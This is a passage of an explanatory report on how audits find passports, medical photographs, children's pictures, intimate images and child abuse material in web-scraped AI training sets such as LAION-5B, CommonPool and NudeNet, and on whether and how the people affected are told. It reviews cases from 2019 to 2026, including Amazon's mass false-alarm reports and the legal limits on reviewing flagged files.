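# Notifying People Whose Sensitive Data Is Found in AI Training Sets

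## What do audits find in training sets, and who is involved?

A training set is the collection of images or text from which an AI model learns. Curators, the people or organizations that assemble and publish these sets, used to pick and label pictures by hand. The largest public sets now come from automated copying of the web, and no one has looked at more than a small fraction of what they list. LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION released in 2022, lists 5.85 billion captioned pictures. DataComp CommonPool followed in 2023 with 12.8 billion.

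Those pictures include passports, medical photographs, family snapshots of children, and non-consensual intimate images (nude or sexual images of adults made or shared without their consent). They also include child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning images or video of the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child. Investigators find such material through audits, which are systematic examinations of a training set's contents. Outsiders carry out most audits that become public, but the developer, the person or company that trains a model on the set, can also do them. Each find concerns a data subject, the person the image or record is about, who usually does not know about it. Whether anyone should tell that person, and who should do so, is still an open question.

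### The path of one photograph

In 2013 a doctor photographed the face of an artist who goes by the name Lapine, as part of a clinical record. The consent form Lapine signed was for the doctor and did not cover use in a dataset. The doctor died in 2018, and in September 2022 Lapine announced that the photograph was in LAION-5B. According to The Decoder's *Patient images in LAION datasets are only a sample*, the artist assumes someone stole the pictures after the doctor's death and put them online.

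That part of the route is guesswork, but LAION documented the rest. The uploader put the picture on a website. The host, the website that stores the original image, gave it an address and a line of alternative text, the words that a screen reader speaks aloud in place of a picture. Common Crawl, a non-profit that has copied the public web since 2008, recorded the page in one of its roughly monthly snapshots. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team then extracted every image address with alternative text from those snapshots and used about 300 small rented machines to download the pictures in batches of 10,000. CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture and a piece of text match, rated each pair. The team removed English pairs that scored below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26, which cut some 50 billion candidates to just under 6 billion.

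That score measures only how well the words fit the picture, so a clinical photograph with an accurate caption passes as easily as a photograph of a chair. The team also ran detectors for pornographic and otherwise disturbing content, but mostly to attach warning scores that users could filter on. It removed only what its filters flagged as illegal and warned that harmful images were "likely to pass".

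LAION published a table in which each row holds a web address, a caption, the picture's dimensions and the scores. In *Questions, answered*, LAION calls its sets "simply indexes to the internet" and explains that it discarded the photographs after scoring them. A curator can therefore truthfully say it holds no images, even though it once downloaded all of them. A German photographer's copyright suit concerns this temporary copy. The Hamburg court's press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, 2025), describes the set as a kind of table of hyperlinks and notes that the curator had downloaded the photograph to compare it with its description. The court held that copy lawful under German exceptions for text and data mining. Germany's Federal Court of Justice took up the photographer's appeal on 3 September 2026, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Fotograf klagt am Bundesgerichtshof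 gegen KI-Training* (2026), and Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December as the date of the ruling. The suit is about the photographer's rights, and no one pictured is a party to it.

Anyone who wants the images has to download them again, usually with a script that visits each address in turn. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025), an audit of CommonPool, reports 2.2 million downloads of the DataComp sets. Many of those were probably of only the table or of small subsets, and nobody knows how many complete image collections exist. But each completed run of the script saves a new copy of the images on a machine that neither the curator nor the host can reach. If the host later deletes an original, the link stops working for future users, but existing copies remain. When Hong and colleagues ran the script in April 2025, 21.4% of the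 links failed, although all had worked two years earlier. The captions and addresses were still in the table.

The last step is training. Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, was trained on parts of LAION-5B. A trained model can store some training examples closely enough to reproduce them, even though it doesn't keep the images as separate files. Researchers call this memorization.

### The parties

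Hong and colleagues sort the people along this path into three groups: those who act on the internet, those who make the dataset and those who use it. The table below simplifies their scheme and adds the auditor and the clearinghouse, who become involved afterwards.

| Party | Part it plays | What it has |
|---|---|---|
| Data subject | The person whom the image or record is about | Often no idea that the picture is online |
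| Uploader | Puts the picture on a website; may be the data subject, a relative, a newspaper or a thief | The file it posted |
| Host | The website that stores the original image | The picture and the uploader's account |
| Curator | Assembles and publishes the training set | Addresses, captions and scores |
| Distributor | Offers the set for download, as the platform Hugging Face does for CommonPool | The table or, for some sets, the pictures |
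| Developer | Trains a model on the set | Its own copies of the pictures, and the model |
| Auditor | Examines the set's contents | Whatever it sampled or matched |
| Clearinghouse | Has the right to receive and check reports of CSAM, like the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States or the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) | Codes of images already on file and, for some, knowledge of the victim |

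One organization can have several roles, and the uploader and the data subject are often different people. A host can write to the account that posted a picture, but the message may not reach the data subject, because the account may belong to a wedding photographer or to someone who cleared out a dead doctor's files.

### How an audit works

Looking at every picture in CommonPool for one second each would take a person about 400 years, working around the clock, so auditors sample the set, search all of it with software, or do both. Hong and colleagues downloaded a random thousandth of CommonPool, counted what they found and scaled up the counts to the whole set. Sampling gives a fair idea of how common something is, but it cannot produce a list of the people affected, because nearly all of them are in the part nobody examined.

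For *Privacy in Image Datasets* (2026), Lohanimit, Wu and colleagues searched all of LAION-400M, an earlier set of 400 million image-text pairs, for pregnancy ultrasounds. They trained a classifier that was about 97% accurate on a test set and ran it on every entry. It flagged 1,364 images, of which 1,045 remained after they removed duplicates and 833 after they checked by hand. The manual check matters because even a tiny error rate produces many false alarms across hundreds of millions of images. Software then read any text in the 833 images and marked names, places, dates and phone numbers.

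For CSAM, auditors rely on hash matching, which compares a short code computed from a file with a list of codes for known images. Exact, or cryptographic, codes change completely if one pixel changes, while perceptual codes, such as those produced by Microsoft's PhotoDNA, survive resizing and small edits. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, an audit of LAION-5B, Thiel (2023) used both, along with classifiers and a search for near neighbours of known images, and had outside parties verify the new candidates. Matching lets auditors check files without anyone viewing them. When LAION later cleaned the set, it compared its entries with about 16 million codes from C3P and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and removed 2,236 links without opening any of them (LAION, 2024). Matching misses images that are not on the list, so a count that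 relies on it alone is a minimum.

### What the audits find, and who knows the person

Identity documents are the simplest case because they name the person they concern. Hong and colleagues found credit cards, driving licences, passports, birth certificates and social security numbers in their sample, and they estimated that the full set links to at least 136,000 images of résumés belonging to people who also have a public presence online. A résumé often includes a phone number and an email address as well. Some also name other people, such as referees, a father, or children with their dates of birth. The auditor usually can't establish whether the owner or a thief posted the document.

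Whether an auditor can identify the person in a medical image depends on the picture. Software detected at least one piece of private information in 191 of the 833 ultrasounds, and 18 had a name, a place, a date and a phone number together. Invitations to baby showers were among the most revealing. These figures are rough, because in a hand-checked subset the software found only 35% of the names present, and more than a third of the names it reported were wrong. Some of the 833 images also show scanning machines or stock models rather than patients. Lapine's photograph shows a face, apparently with no name attached, so Lapine and the clinic could identify it but an auditor could not.

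The text around an ordinary picture of a child often identifies the child. Human Rights Watch (2024) found photographs of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in LAION-5B, some with details that made the child easy to trace. It was concerned that developers had trained models on the set and that people had then used those models to make sexually explicit fakes of other children. If a picture has no identifying details, the parent, school or newspaper that posted it will still know who the child is, and an auditor may have to go through them to reach the family.

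Non-consensual intimate images are harder to recognise because a picture seldom shows whether the person in it agreed. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, found some in ImageNet, a widely used research set, where the setting showed that the camera was hidden or unwelcome. Most images offer no such clue. In *Evaluation without Generation* (2026), researchers ran a CSAM detector over adult images they had collected from the web and deleted what it flagged. They acknowledged that non-consensual images of adults might remain and promised to delete the sets on publication. An auditor typically doesn't know the person's name or that they are a victim, though whoever made or leaked the image knows both. The person shown may not know that the image is in a training set or, if it was taken covertly, that it exists.

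An auditor who finds CSAM, unlike one who finds a passport, usually has no idea who the person in the image is and has good reason not to look, but the clearinghouse may already know. *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, from the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), covers NudeNet, a set of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to build nudity detectors. It reports that image matching and manual review found nearly 680 images that C3P knew or suspected to be CSAM or other abusive material involving minors. More than 120 showed identified or known victims, including Canadian and American survivors. If an image is not on any list of known images, possibly only the abuser and the victim can tell who the child is.

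### Why people seldom find out for themselves

Scheuerman, Weathington and colleagues (2023), in *From Human to Data to Dataset*, studied 125 image sets that researchers had built from the web, public places and public records, and asked how someone pictured in one could trace the image. They found two barriers, awareness and control. In their invented example, an events photographer posts weddings and birthday parties on the photo site Flickr, and several research teams scrape the album. The photographer doesn't know, and the guests, who never uploaded anything, are even less likely to know. The website exposing.ai was set up to help, but it covers six sets of Flickr pictures and searches mainly by the uploader's username, so it is more useful to the photographer than to the guests.

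LAION's curators responded to privacy complaints by offering a lookup tool, a service that lets people search for themselves in a dataset or a breach. People could find their pictures and ask for their removal. Hong and colleagues report that the search site has since gone offline, and point out that strangers could use it to gather information about other people. Their main objection, which also applies to CommonPool's opt-out service, is that people have to suspect their data is there before they search for it, and few have any reason to. Most of the résumés the auditors could date were online before 2022, when hardly anyone outside the field expected a CV to be used to train an image generator.

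Those who do find themselves have limited control. According to The Decoder, in 2022 LAION considered removal requests only for images tied to data such as a name or phone number, which would have excluded Lapine. LAION now accepts requests from people who appear in an image, but says it cannot act on old releases that circulate by file-sharing. Other sets disappear from public view. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026), an audit of the face-recognition set WebFace42M, reports that the official download site has become a parking page. A person could not check the set today, although the researchers' copy from December 2024 still exists.

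### Three things that "disclosure" can mean

When auditors say they disclosed a finding, they may mean they told the person whose data they found, an organization able to act, or the public.

Direct notice is a message sent to the specific person affected. It requires a name and a working address, which an auditor may well have when the data is a résumé but will almost never have when it is a hidden-camera picture.

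A host can delete a picture, a curator can delete a link, and a distributor can stop a download, all without learning who is in the image. For NudeNet, C3P sent a removal notice to Academic Torrents, which had offered the set since 2019. It matters which body is told first, because each controls a different copy. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, a summary of the LAION-5B audit, records that the researchers reported the image addresses to NCMEC and C3P, which can press hosts to take pictures down. The table of links belonged to LAION, which complains that it heard of the findings from Bloomberg one day before publication, weeks or months after the researchers knew. LAION withdrew the set at once and says an earlier warning would have closed off the links sooner.

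Public notice is a general announcement that names no one and reaches only those who happen to see it. Research papers and press releases usually give only this kind of notice. Naming people in a public notice would make matters worse. The WebFace42M researchers published overall rates but withheld their lists of matched identities because the people on them had never agreed to be matched.

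## Whom have auditors told so far?

Auditors have told clearinghouses, curators, governments and the press what they found. In the best-documented cases, from 2019 to 2025, hardly anyone reports having told the people in the pictures. The main exception is the oldest case, in which newspaper reporters told them.

### Reporters and the face datasets, 2019

Researchers used to take large numbers of faces from the photo site Flickr. One of the resulting datasets, MegaFace, contained nearly 4 million photographs of 672,000 people, and companies and government agencies around the world had downloaded it thousands of times by October 2019. That month two New York Times reporters, Kashmir Hill and Aaron Krolik, traced some of the pictures in *How Photos of Your Kids Are Powering Surveillance Technology* to a mother in Evanston, Illinois, who had joined Flickr in 2005, posted snapshots of her two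 children and mostly forgotten the account. According to *Public Access, Private Faces*, a summary of the investigation, many Flickr users were surprised and upset when reporters told them that they or their relatives were in the dataset.

Flickr pictures are tied to accounts, so the reporters could write to the uploader and reach the children through a parent. Telling people was also useful because an Illinois privacy law may have given some of those pictured grounds to sue, which they couldn't do without knowing about the dataset. But the reporters needed only enough people for a story, and most of the 672,000 would have had to learn about it from the newspaper.

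NBC News had done something similar that March with Diversity in Faces, a set of about a million Flickr photographs that IBM had released to help make face recognition less biased. Its reporter told several photographers that their work was in the set, but this did not directly notify the friends and strangers they had photographed.

Hill and Krolik's article drew on a study of MegaFace by Adam Harvey, who investigates where face datasets come from. KIM, a research group in Karlsruhe that works with Harvey, credits his earlier research with forcing Microsoft, Duke University and Stanford University to delete face datasets of their own. KIM does not mention anyone telling the people whose faces were in those datasets.

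### Lapine's own search, 2022

Lapine, an artist whose clinical photographs ended up in LAION-5B, learned of them through her own search, not from an auditor. She used Have I Been Trained, a site where artists can check whether their work is in the set. Ars Technica's *Artist finds private medical record photos in popular AI training data set* (2022) describes how she uploaded a recent photograph of her face instead of searching by text, and the site returned two before-and-after pictures from 2013. A search for her name would have found nothing, because no name is attached to the pictures.

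A tool like exposing.ai would not have helped Lapine, who had no idea where her pictures were. According to Simon Fraser University's *Brett Gaylor in the New York Times*, exposing.ai's makers left out face recognition to protect privacy, so people can search only for pictures they can already point to. Only a search by face could have worked for her, but that is also the kind of search most open to abuse.

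A friend then asked on LAION's public chat server how to get the pictures removed from the set. Romain Beaumont, a LAION engineer, replied that the best way was to ask the website hosting them to take them down. "We are not hosting any of these images," he wrote. Deleting the original does stop anyone from copying it again. But Lapine believed that someone had stolen the pictures from her late doctor's files, so following the advice meant asking an unknown website to delete pictures it should never have had.

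The friend also asked about the copy held by Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Beaumont suggested distributing a list of unwanted web addresses that developers could choose to skip. For a private medical photograph, this would make its location public without ensuring that developers skipped it.

Lapine wanted anyone to be able to have a picture removed "without sacrificing personal information", but LAION's removal form required a name. LAION did not answer Ars Technica's request for comment before publication.

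While checking her account, the journalists found thousands of similar patient photographs in the set. They do not report contacting any of those patients, and it is hard to see how they could have done so decently. Face-search services can often identify a person from a photograph, but using one would have meant submitting patients' medical photographs to a commercial search engine. For everyone except Lapine, the article was a public notice, from which a patient could have learned only that the set contained such pictures.

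### Stanford and LAION-5B, 2023

The best-known audit began when an outside party approached the Stanford Internet Observatory after finding what looked like problem material in a LAION dataset and getting nobody to act on it, David Thiel told Hendrix (2023) in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reports that LAION's leaders had discussed the possibility of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in their datasets on the chat server as early as 2021. The evidence remained anecdotal. Thiel said there was no proper count because the law bars people from searching for such images, and anyone who came across one would have had to report it.

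The team started work in September 2023. It sent web addresses to Microsoft's PhotoDNA service, which fetched the pictures, so they never passed through Stanford's machines. The first sample, taken from the outside party's tip, produced no matches. Later samples did, and the team passed the addresses to C3P, whose analysts are allowed to view the images. The analysts removed false alarms and marked pictures in which they could not judge the person's age. The final count was 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside checkers validated 1,008.

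Those figures understate what was in the set when developers trained on it, because about 30% of the addresses the team checked no longer worked. Thiel told Hendrix his gut feeling was that the true number might be two to five times what he had found. He also saw many non-consensual intimate images of people who might or might not have been adults, which he considered a separate problem. The team reported only the suspected CSAM to the clearinghouses.

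After telling the clearinghouses, the auditors told reporters, including those at 404 Media, who had the study before publication. LAION learned of the study from the press and took down LAION-5B and the older LAION-400M on 19 December 2023. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION (2023) said in a public statement that day that European data protection law required the immediate deletion of such data. It also urged all LAION-5B users, who held the pictures, to delete or clean their copies.

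Neither the Stanford Internet Observatory nor LAION mentions contacting any victims. This is largely because the Stanford team matched files without looking at them, which spared victims another set of viewers but also left the team unable to identify anyone to notify. Only the clearinghouses could have linked a match to a person, and only in some cases. Neither Stanford nor LAION says what the clearinghouses did next.

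Cleaning the dataset raised a problem much like the one in Beaumont's advice to Lapine. Dataset repositories log every change, so deleting a few thousand links would have left a public record of exactly those links. Thiel told Hendrix that he had started the project hoping simply to find and remove the links, but grew less optimistic as this problem became clear.

To hide which links had matched, LAION deleted far more than it needed to. Re-LAION-5B, the cleaned version it released on 30 August 2024, leaves out 2,236 links that LAION removed as matches. Stanford's codes accounted for 1,714 matches, C3P's for 1,129 and the Internet Watch Foundation's for 18, with many links on more than one list. LAION also removed tens of millions of other entries, so anyone who compares the old and new versions finds mostly harmless links. Developers can use the difference to clean their own copies without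 learning which links matched.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and argues that it refutes larger estimates. About 1,200 of those links were probably dead by then, so the figure may well overstate how much known material was still reachable. But the set could once have contained more, because LAION used only exact codes and lists of known images. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online* (2024), Richard Vencu, a LAION engineer, had said of the original filters that "there's no guarantee all of them are out". The new method is much better, but it cannot guarantee that either. Thiel praised the cleaning and said the next step was to withdraw the models trained on the old set, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

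Hiding the removed links among millions of others protects victims from strangers, but it also means that survivors cannot use anything LAION has published to find out whether their own images were in LAION-5B. A survivor would have to suspect it first and then ask a clearinghouse.

### Human Rights Watch and the children's photographs, 2024

Human Rights Watch found children in ordinary family and school pictures, often with names attached. An early check of 600 images turned up 41 photographs of children. Just Security's *Children's Personal Photos Are Powering AI Exploitation* describes one of them, a baby whose name was in the web address and whose picture carried the exact location of her grandparents' house. A larger review then covered less than 0.0001% of the set. In June 2024 Human Rights Watch (2024) announced that it had found 170 photographs of Brazilian children, and in July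 Human Rights Watch's *Australia* added 190 of Australian children. One Australian caption gave the full names and ages of two small boys and the name of their preschool. The organization could find no information about the boys elsewhere on the internet.

Information Age, an Australian technology publication, puts the sample at 5,850 links. LAION objected that the sample was tiny and handpicked, and could not represent the whole dataset. That is a fair reason not to scale the figures up to 5.85 billion entries, and Human Rights Watch did not do so, saying only that its count was probably far too low. The objection has no bearing on whether to tell the families in the sample, because they are affected whether or not the sample is typical.

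The published totals use different units. The two announcements add up to 360 photographs, while LAION logged 399 links, including 41 from a first report. By September, Human Rights Watch was counting children instead, in *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024). A photograph can show several children, so there would have been more families to tell than photographs. LAION also disputed how many of the links were sensitive. It could confirm private information in only some of them, but removed them all as a precaution.

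Human Rights Watch gave LAION more warning than Stanford had. According to LAION's log, the researcher Hye Jung Han made contact on 30 May 2024, eleven days before the Brazilian announcement, and LAION confirmed on 1 June that the pictures were in the set. In an update to the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, Human Rights Watch (2024) wrote that by 16 August it still had no confirmation that they had been removed. It later checked the cleaned release and found the reported photographs gone. The delay probably did not expose anyone further through LAION itself, because it had kept the set offline since December 2023.

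Han told Roytburg (2024), in *AI models illegally training on real children*, that she wanted LAION not only to remove the pictures she had found but also to stop collecting children's data and to remove it regularly. She said LAION had committed to neither of these further steps.

LAION replied that removing links does little, because the original photographs stay online, where others can scrape them again into datasets that no outsider will ever see. So it urged Human Rights Watch to "reach out to the individuals or their guardians" and encourage them to take the pictures down. It told Information Age more bluntly that parents "should behave responsibly" and not post private details about their children on the public internet.

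Han rejected this way of dividing the work. She told Roytburg that parents should be able to share pictures with family and friends, and should not have to protect children from a technology that nobody can guard against. The Australian findings partly support her. Schools and hired photographers had uploaded some of the pictures, and one came from a YouTube video that its maker had set to "unlisted", which kept it out of YouTube's search results. LAION denied that its dataset linked to anything outside the public internet. An unlisted video is public in the sense that anyone with the address can open it, but its maker had still done roughly what LAION was advising.

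Telling a family that a picture is in the set does not make the family responsible for it, though both sides conflated the two. LAION's argument depends on someone telling families, because a parent who doesn't know about a picture, or has forgotten it, will not ask a website to delete it. LAION had the same links and captions as Human Rights Watch and could have written to the schools and websites itself.

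There is no sign that anyone told the families. The two announcements, the submission to the UN committee and the September update do not mention contact with any family or quote a parent or child from the photographs. Human Rights Watch states that the children and their families did not know their pictures were being used, but does not explain how it established this. For most of the families, the only notice available was in its publications, in which it withheld the children's names but described several pictures closely enough that a parent might recognise one.

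Human Rights Watch put its effort into changing the rules. It called for laws against scraping children's data and suggested that the UN committee ask Brazil whether it would help the affected children obtain a remedy. On 2 July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority temporarily barred Meta from training AI on its Brazilian users' personal data. Human Rights Watch says the decision included two arguments that matched its recommendations. Letters to a few hundred families would not have led to the ban, but no family learned from the ban that its picture was in LAION-5B.

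### C3P and NudeNet, 2025

In October 2025, C3P reported nearly 680 images in NudeNet. Unusually for an auditor, it already knew some of the people, and more than 120 of the images showed identified or known victims, though the number of people may be smaller. The review did not look for abuse material that was new to C3P, so the total is a minimum.

Academic Torrents stopped offering the identified images after C3P's removal notice, but by then the set had been available there for more than six years. C3P found more than 250 academic works that had cited the set, used it, or used a classifier trained on it, and looked more closely at 50 of them. Thirteen had used the images themselves, so those researchers probably had copies. Twenty-nine had relied on the classifier or model, and those researchers may never have had any of the images. At least one research group that used the set worked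 at Canadian institutions.

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection does not mention writing to those researchers or telling the victims. It recommends that distributors check their datasets and give users a way to report what they find, and that research ethics boards ask where training data comes from.

The lack of any mention of notification is weaker evidence here than in the Human Rights Watch case that nobody was told, because a charity that deals with survivors of child abuse has good reason to keep any contact with them out of a press release. C3P may have told some survivors or decided against it, and an outsider cannot tell which. The public announcement still reached survivors as well as researchers. Someone who knew that their images circulated could learn from the news that the set contained pictures of identified victims, but not whether they were one of them.

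### The cases side by side

| Case | What the finder found | Whom the finder told | What came down | Contact with data subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaFace, 2019 (reporters at The New York Times) | Flickr pictures in a set showing 672,000 people | Some Flickr users, then the public | Nothing as a direct result of telling people | Yes, with some of them or their relatives |
| Lapine, 2022 | Two of her own clinical photographs; Ars Technica then saw thousands of similar ones | LAION, through a friend; the public | Nothing at the time | Lapine found herself; no reported contact with other patients |
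| LAION-5B, 2023 (Thiel) | 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, 1,008 validated | NCMEC, C3P and the press | The whole set, then 2,236 links from the cleaned version | None reported |
| LAION-5B, 2024 (Human Rights Watch) | 170 Brazilian and 190 Australian photographs | LAION, the press, governments and a UN committee | All the links it reported | None reported |
| NudeNet, 2025 (Canadian Centre for Child Protection) | Nearly 680 images, more than 120 of identified or known victims | Academic Torrents and the public | The identified images, from that site | None reported |

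The finders in the last three rows contacted whoever could delete something, and deletion followed. The reporters in the first row looked for the people affected because they wanted to hear from them. Auditors have a clear procedure for getting a link removed and a clear sign that it has worked, but they have neither for notifying a person.

Stanford's team had no names, and the journalists did not know who the patients in the pictures were, which explains why those people were not told. But Human Rights Watch had children's full names and a preschool, and C3P knew some of the victims. Neither has published its reasons for not notifying them. Tracing a family takes time, and an unexpected message about a child's picture can frighten people or look like a scam. Notifying people also appears to have been no one's job in these cases.

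Auditors may have contacted some people privately without reporting it. This is quite likely for C3P, which would not publicise such contact. It is less likely for Human Rights Watch, which published no parents' reactions, though one would have strengthened its case, as one did for the reporters in 2019.

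## How certain must a finder be before telling anyone?

A finder may be wrong about what an item is or about whom it concerns. A message about a harmless picture alarms someone needlessly, while a message to the wrong person also reveals a stranger's résumé, illness or history of abuse. A finder who is 90% sure of the item and 90% sure of the person will be right about both only about 81% of the time.

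How much doubt is acceptable depends on what the finder plans to do. LAION could delete tens of millions of harmless links to hide 2,236 bad ones and still have a usable dataset of billions of links. Anyone cleaning a dataset can use a detector that flags far too much, but the resulting list is a poor basis for contacting people.

### Amazon's million reports

Amazon scans pictures and videos from the public web before it trains its models on them. In 2025 its software flagged 1,098,047 items as possible CSAM, and Amazon removed them and reported them to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse. People reviewed the flagged items only afterwards. In a letter of 22 April 2026 to Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon (2026) wrote that 4,376 of the items were CSAM and that it had retracted the other 1,093,671 reports. An item on the original list therefore had about a 0.4%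 chance of being CSAM.

A loose matching threshold is one cause. Amazon's tool compared files with a database of known abuse images. Two different pictures almost never share an exact code, so Amazon must have accepted approximate matches between perceptual codes. The operator of such a tool has to decide how close two codes must be to count as a match. A strict limit misses altered copies, while a loose one catches them along with unrelated pictures that have similar codes. According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg investigation, an Amazon spokesperson said the company had deliberately chosen an "over-inclusive threshold".

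The other cause is that CSAM is rare in ordinary web data. Amazon says only that it scanned "billions" of items. Suppose it scanned two billion. Confirmed CSAM would then make up about one item in 457,000, and the tool would have wrongly flagged about one harmless item in 1,800. An error rate of one in 1,800 sounds very good, but harmless items are so much more common that the errors swamp the true finds. In general, the number of false alarms per true find is

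f × (1 − p) / (s × p),

where p is the share of items that are CSAM, f is the share of harmless items that the tool flags, and s is the share of CSAM that it catches. With two billion items, the tool would have had to misjudge fewer than one harmless item in 457,000 before most of its alarms were true. A different total would change both rates but not the ratio of 250 to one.

A faulty list of known images could also produce false alarms, but there is little sign of that. Concentrix (2024), an outside contractor, audited NCMEC's own list. NCMEC's *Helping Child Survivors Fight to Remove Sex Abuse Images* reports that the reviewers judged 99.99% of 538,922 images and videos to be CSAM. Amazon has not named the database it used.

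Other searches of training sets have produced far fewer false alarms, as the next table shows. The third row comes from a check of the tool that blurs faces in CommonPool. Hong and colleagues ran a second face detector on 100,000 images and manually checked the 1,445 in which only the second detector found a face. Of these, 854 showed people, 357 drawings or cartoons, and 234 no face.

| Search | Items flagged | Confirmed by people | Share confirmed |
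|---|---|---|---|
| Known CSAM in web data (Amazon) | 1,098,047 | 4,376 | 0.4% |
| Résumés in a sample of CommonPool (Hong and colleagues) | 3,634 | 805 | 22% |
| Faces that CommonPool's blurring tool missed (Hong and colleagues) | 1,445 | 854 | 59% |
| Pregnancy ultrasounds in LAION-400M (Lohanimit and colleagues) | 1,045 | 833 | 80% |

The ultrasound search did best even though ultrasounds are rare in LAION-400M. At the 3% error rate its classifier showed in testing, it would have made 12 million mistakes on 400 million entries. It flagged only 1,045 images, not counting duplicates, so it must have been much stricter than the test figure suggests. Test accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how many flagged items are real. A stricter search also misses more real items, and nobody can notify the people whose pictures it missed.

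Amazon did not say in its reports how uncertain the matches were. According to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* (2026), NCMEC learned about the false alarms only in January 2026. NCMEC's form has a single box marked "Generative AI", which companies tick for anything from AI-made images to old images in training data. Amazon accounted for 380,000 of the reports with that box ticked in the first half of 2025. The New York Times took the total as evidence of a flood of AI-made images, although Amazon says that none of its reports concerned AI-made material. After it became known what the box covered, Pfefferkorn wrote to NCMEC believing that all 380,000 reports were hits on known CSAM, and had to add a correction about the false alarms. Other companies may also be overcounting. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024), a study of social media companies'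 transparency data, found strong signs that current CSAM statistics are large overcounts.

If someone had sent messages based on Amazon's original list, about 250 of every 251 would have been about a picture that was not CSAM.

### Who may look

A person can settle most of these doubts by looking at the item. Reviewing Amazon's flagged items at ten seconds each would take roughly 3,000 hours, which a large company can easily manage. For CSAM, though, the law prevents most finders from looking.

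In the United States, section 2252A of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to knowingly possess CSAM or to access it with intent to view it. The section has no exception for research, but it offers a defence to someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, without showing them to anyone else. That protects a person who finds an image by accident, but not an auditor who checks a few hundred matches to see which are real. In England and Wales, the courts treat knowingly downloading such an image as making one, which carries a higher maximum sentence than possession.

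These rules are justified because each viewing harms the child again, but they also mean that the person who finds a suspect file usually cannot be the one who confirms it. US law largely shields online service providers from liability when they handle CSAM in order to report it, which is presumably why Amazon's staff could check the flagged items. A university team has no comparable protection, and the Stanford team left the judgement to C3P's analysts.

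Checking takes training. National hotlines assess millions of reports a year and ask hosts to remove what they confirm, according to *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?* (Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou, 2026). That paper is a study of triple verification, in which three reviewers examine the same item. Even specialists are sometimes unsure, and C3P's analysts could not judge the age of the people in some of the LAION-5B pictures.

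Uncertainty about age also affects intimate images that appear to show adults. An auditor may generally open one, but if the person turns out to be under 18, the auditor has viewed CSAM. Opening it would also seldom show whether an adult had consented, so the auditor takes a legal risk and may learn very little.

Finders can inspect passports, résumés and school photographs directly. Hong and colleagues could open every document they counted, and Human Rights Watch could read the names beside the children's pictures.

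### Keeping a record of where a file came from

Because one body finds CSAM and another confirms it, the finder has to pass on enough for the reviewer to locate the file. Amazon did not do this in 2025. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's reporting service, the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that the company had given almost no information about where the material came from, who had shared it or whether it was still online. She called the reports "inactionable". NCMEC also told Pfefferkorn that the reports did not include the file or even its code.

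NCMEC lists more than 12,000 further reports of CSAM that other companies found in training data in 2025, and McNulty said that AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon included the key details. Grassley (2026) quotes NCMEC as saying that US law does not specify what a report must contain.

Amazon has given more than one explanation. In January 2026 a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the data came from external sources, so "we don't have the data that comprises an actionable report". But an Amazon representative had told NCMEC that the systems were "intentionally designed not to collect or retain information about the underlying content", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). The first explanation suggests that Amazon never received the information, while under the second Amazon chose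 not to collect or keep it. By April, Amazon had identified web addresses for the confirmed items "where available" and given them to NCMEC, so it could recover at least some of the sources. It has not published how many of the 4,376 items came with an address.

Amazon has since changed its procedure. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026), NCMEC told Grassley in August 2026 that Amazon staff now check matches from the public web before reporting them, and that the reports include the source address, the file name and the file itself.

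Anyone who wants to notify the child in a picture has two ways to identify them. If the child is a known victim, the file or its code may be enough. Magnet Forensics, which makes software for investigators, describes a tool that matches files against those of victims NCMEC has already identified. If the child is unknown, investigators need the web address, which leads to a host, then perhaps to the account that posted the picture, and from there to the child. Amazon's 1,098,047 original reports contained neither a code nor an address, so nobody could have used them to notify anyone, even if all of them had been genuine.

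The same is true of lawful pictures. A photograph of a child in school uniform may mean nothing to an auditor, but the page it came from belongs to a school that can reach the parents. A developer that deletes the picture without saving its web address protects its model but loses this way of reaching the family. The loss may be permanent because web addresses stop working, and more than a fifth of CommonPool's links failed within about two years. The finder has to save the address, the date and a code for the file when they find the picture.

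Keeping such records is risky because a list of web addresses that matched CSAM would show people where to find the material, and a list of leaked passports would be valuable to thieves. This is a good reason to give the records to a clearinghouse or lock them away, and not to publish them. It is a weaker reason to destroy them, since a developer that trains on billions of pictures of people already holds far more information about them than a short table of addresses would add.

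### From a résumé to its owner

A finder who knows a document is real still has to find the right person. Hong and colleagues' CommonPool audit went further than most in doing this, because the auditors wanted to show that the résumés belonged to real people.

The auditors used software to extract the text from images in their sample of 12.8 million entries, a thousandth of the set, and searched it for words such as "résumé", "curriculum vitae" and "cover letter". On 100 test images, the best of the four text-reading programs they tried found about 68% of the words, and about 43% of what it reported was wrong. The privacy software they ran on the text also mislabeled random strings of digits as identity and account numbers. The auditors therefore opened the flagged images themselves and counted only those that passed this check.

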